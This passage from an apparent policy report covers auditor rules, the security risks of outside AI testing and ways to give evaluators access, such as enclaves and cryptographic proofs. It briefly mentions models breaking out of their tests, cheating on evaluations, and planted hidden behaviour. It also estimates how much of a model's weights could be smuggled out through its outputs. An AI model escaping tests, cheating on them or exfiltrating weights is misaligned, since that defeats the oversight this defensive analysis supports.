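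The 2025 version of California's AB 1405, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require anyone carrying out a state-mandated AI audit to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee. The agency would publish information about auditors and let people report misconduct. Auditors could not take a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. Enrolment is a lower barrier than needing an invitation from OpenAI, and a public register would give new firms some visibility. The waiting period could make recruitment harder, because many experts in the field move between evaluators and developers.

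| Measure | Gives an evaluator a right to the model? | Makes a developer hire someone? | Sets entry conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | The auditor must be independent |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | No | No, but rewards certification | Yes, the attorney general designates certifiers |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | No | No | Yes, enrolment and conduct rules |
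| EU code, before release | No | Yes, with two exemptions | Yes, expertise, security and independence |
| EU code, after release | No, but evaluators can apply for free access | No | Each developer publishes its criteria |
| EU powers to evaluate models | Only if the Commission appoints it | No | The Commission selects the experts |

Audit laws could direct more money to firms that already do audits. Accounting and consulting companies know how to sell compliance work to large clients, and specialists in biology or cyberattacks may end up as their subcontractors. A grant could help a specialist prepare for this market by paying for insurance, record-keeping and training in audit methods, but it would do little for a group that wanted to test a model a month before release.

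The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms and gives the auditors access to source code and all relevant data (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). A state could add a similar access clause to an audit law without having to choose the auditors itself.

### What developers fear from outside testers

Laws leave developers with a security problem. Hurel and colleagues studied it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all. They sorted the risks of outside testing into seven categories, which the table lists with invented examples and possible remedies.

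| Risk in the RUSI report | Example | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | Keep them on the developer's servers |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on the test outputs | Limit the total output |
| Model manipulation | A tester with permission to change the model plants a hidden behaviour | Use a separate copy and delete it afterwards |
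| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A way round the safeguards spreads before the developer can fix it | Agree on a reporting period |
| Accidental exposure | A tester leaves results on an open server | Keep the results on the developer's machines |
| Credential compromise | Thieves steal a login, as happened to METR with a key to public models | Tie the login to one approved device |
| Access persistence | A tester's account still works after the test | Make accounts expire automatically |

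The developer could apply most of these remedies itself, however small the evaluator is, which weakens the case for admitting only organisations with large security departments. The report's seven headings don't include the danger of models breaking out of their own tests, which became obvious when it happened two months after the report appeared.

Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of each risk for six types of access and assign the protections to developers, evaluators or both. A shared scheme would help newcomers, who could prepare once for several developers instead of negotiating every requirement separately. But it could also become a checklist that only wealthy evaluators can complete. Hurel and colleagues include proportionality among their principles, so a group that only sends questions to a model should not need as much security as one that can read its weights.

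### Monitored connections and secure rooms

Evaluators usually get access through a monitored remote connection to a model on the developer's servers. Developers also limit how fast a model can produce output, partly to protect the weights. The Code lists output rate limits among its security measures, but its testing rules call for adjusting them to bring out a model's full ability.

Simple arithmetic suggests a compromise. Suppose an attacker has broken into the server and can hide pieces of the weights in a model's answers. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, one token can carry at most 17 bits. An output of $n$ tokens can therefore carry at most

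$$\frac{17n}{8}\text{ bytes}.$$

A large agent test like METR's might use 6.84 billion tokens. Even if all of them were output, they could carry about 14.5 gigabytes, or 1.5% of the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. That share is the same whether the test takes a day or 71 days, so a limit on total output would protect the weights as well as a limit on speed would, and the evaluator could finish sooner. A slow connection gives monitors more time to notice an attack, though, so a developer might still want some limit on speed.

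Deeper access is harder to protect in this way. If a tester can download the activations from a single layer of the network, each token might come with 10,000 16-bit numbers, or 20 kilobytes, more than 9,000 times the size of the token itself. An attacker could use that data to reconstruct parts of the model.

Developers can instead let testers work in a secure room on the premises. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, METR's work inside Anthropic showed that it was feasible, at least for a few people the company had known for years. A grant can cover travel and salaries, but a small group may not be able to spare its only biologist for two months. The developer also has to vet and supervise visitors, so it will probably admit fewer groups than it could serve remotely.

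### An enclave test, step by step

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip can also issue a signed statement of exactly which program is running, called an attestation. Suppose a biosecurity group wants to run 322 secret questions on a developer's unreleased model, and neither side wants to show its material to the other.

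1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the results. Both read the code and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. An operator starts the program in an enclave, usually in the developer's data centre.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint. Both sides check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches.
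4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the group sends its encrypted questions. Each side's software releases its key only to the program with the right fingerprint.
5. The program runs the test inside the enclave.
6. It releases the results, along with a signed record of the program, the model file and the question set.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the keys in its memory disappear.

The results reveal very little about the weights, since a list of which of the 322 questions the model got right takes only 322 bits, or about 40 bytes. The group learns far more from that list than from a total score, so accepting the total alone would lose useful detail and do little more to protect the weights.

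Enclaves could be especially useful to newcomers because the developer does not need to trust them with the model or its answers. Enclaves would also help a group whose questions are too hazardous to send to a company. Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its parameters. For instance, an evaluator could send a fine-tuning program into the enclave and receive only the test results of the retrained model.

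OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, has piloted enclave testing. A pilot can show that the steps work, but a frontier model is harder to test this way because the protection has to cover every chip it runs on. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least eight H200 chips just to hold its weights at 8 bits per parameter. Security researchers have also broken several generations of enclaves, sometimes by tampering with the hardware. If the machine is in the developer's building, the evaluator has to trust that nobody there will tamper with it.

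The larger drawback for evaluators is that they can't read the answers, so they could miss refusals or cheating. The same is true when an institute runs their test for them. The two sides can agree to count refusals, but they have to anticipate each problem. An enclave therefore suits a question set that has already worked on many public models much better than it suits a long agent test. It keeps people from looking in but doesn't stop the model from attacking outside systems, so the evaluator still needs a sandbox.

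### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. A developer publishes a fingerprint of its model without revealing the model, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers. Making the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method can't yet be used for long tests of the largest models.

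The fingerprint is easy to produce and useful by itself. If a developer gave an evaluator a signed fingerprint of the version it tested and published another at release, outsiders could see whether the two were the same file. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outsiders had to accept Anthropic's statement that the differences between the tested and released versions were not significant. If the fingerprints did not match, the evaluator could ask why. A mismatch would not prove that anything was wrong, since a developer may compress a model to make it cheaper to run.

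| Method | What a new evaluator still needs | What a grant could pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored connection | An invitation and a secure login | Security staff and logging software |
| On-site room | Vetting, and staff who can be away for weeks | Salaries and travel |
| Secure enclave | A developer willing to run the agreed program | Free software and an independent attempt to break it |
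| Cryptographic proof | A developer willing to produce one | Research to make proofs cheaper |

Enclave software is probably the best of these investments for a funder who wants to help newcomers, because one well-tested program could serve many evaluators and developers. Companies may pay for some of the hardware themselves, since the Code's signatories promise to protect unreleased models with attested enclaves "as appropriate". A company that builds enclaves to prevent theft could choose to use the same machines to give testers access.
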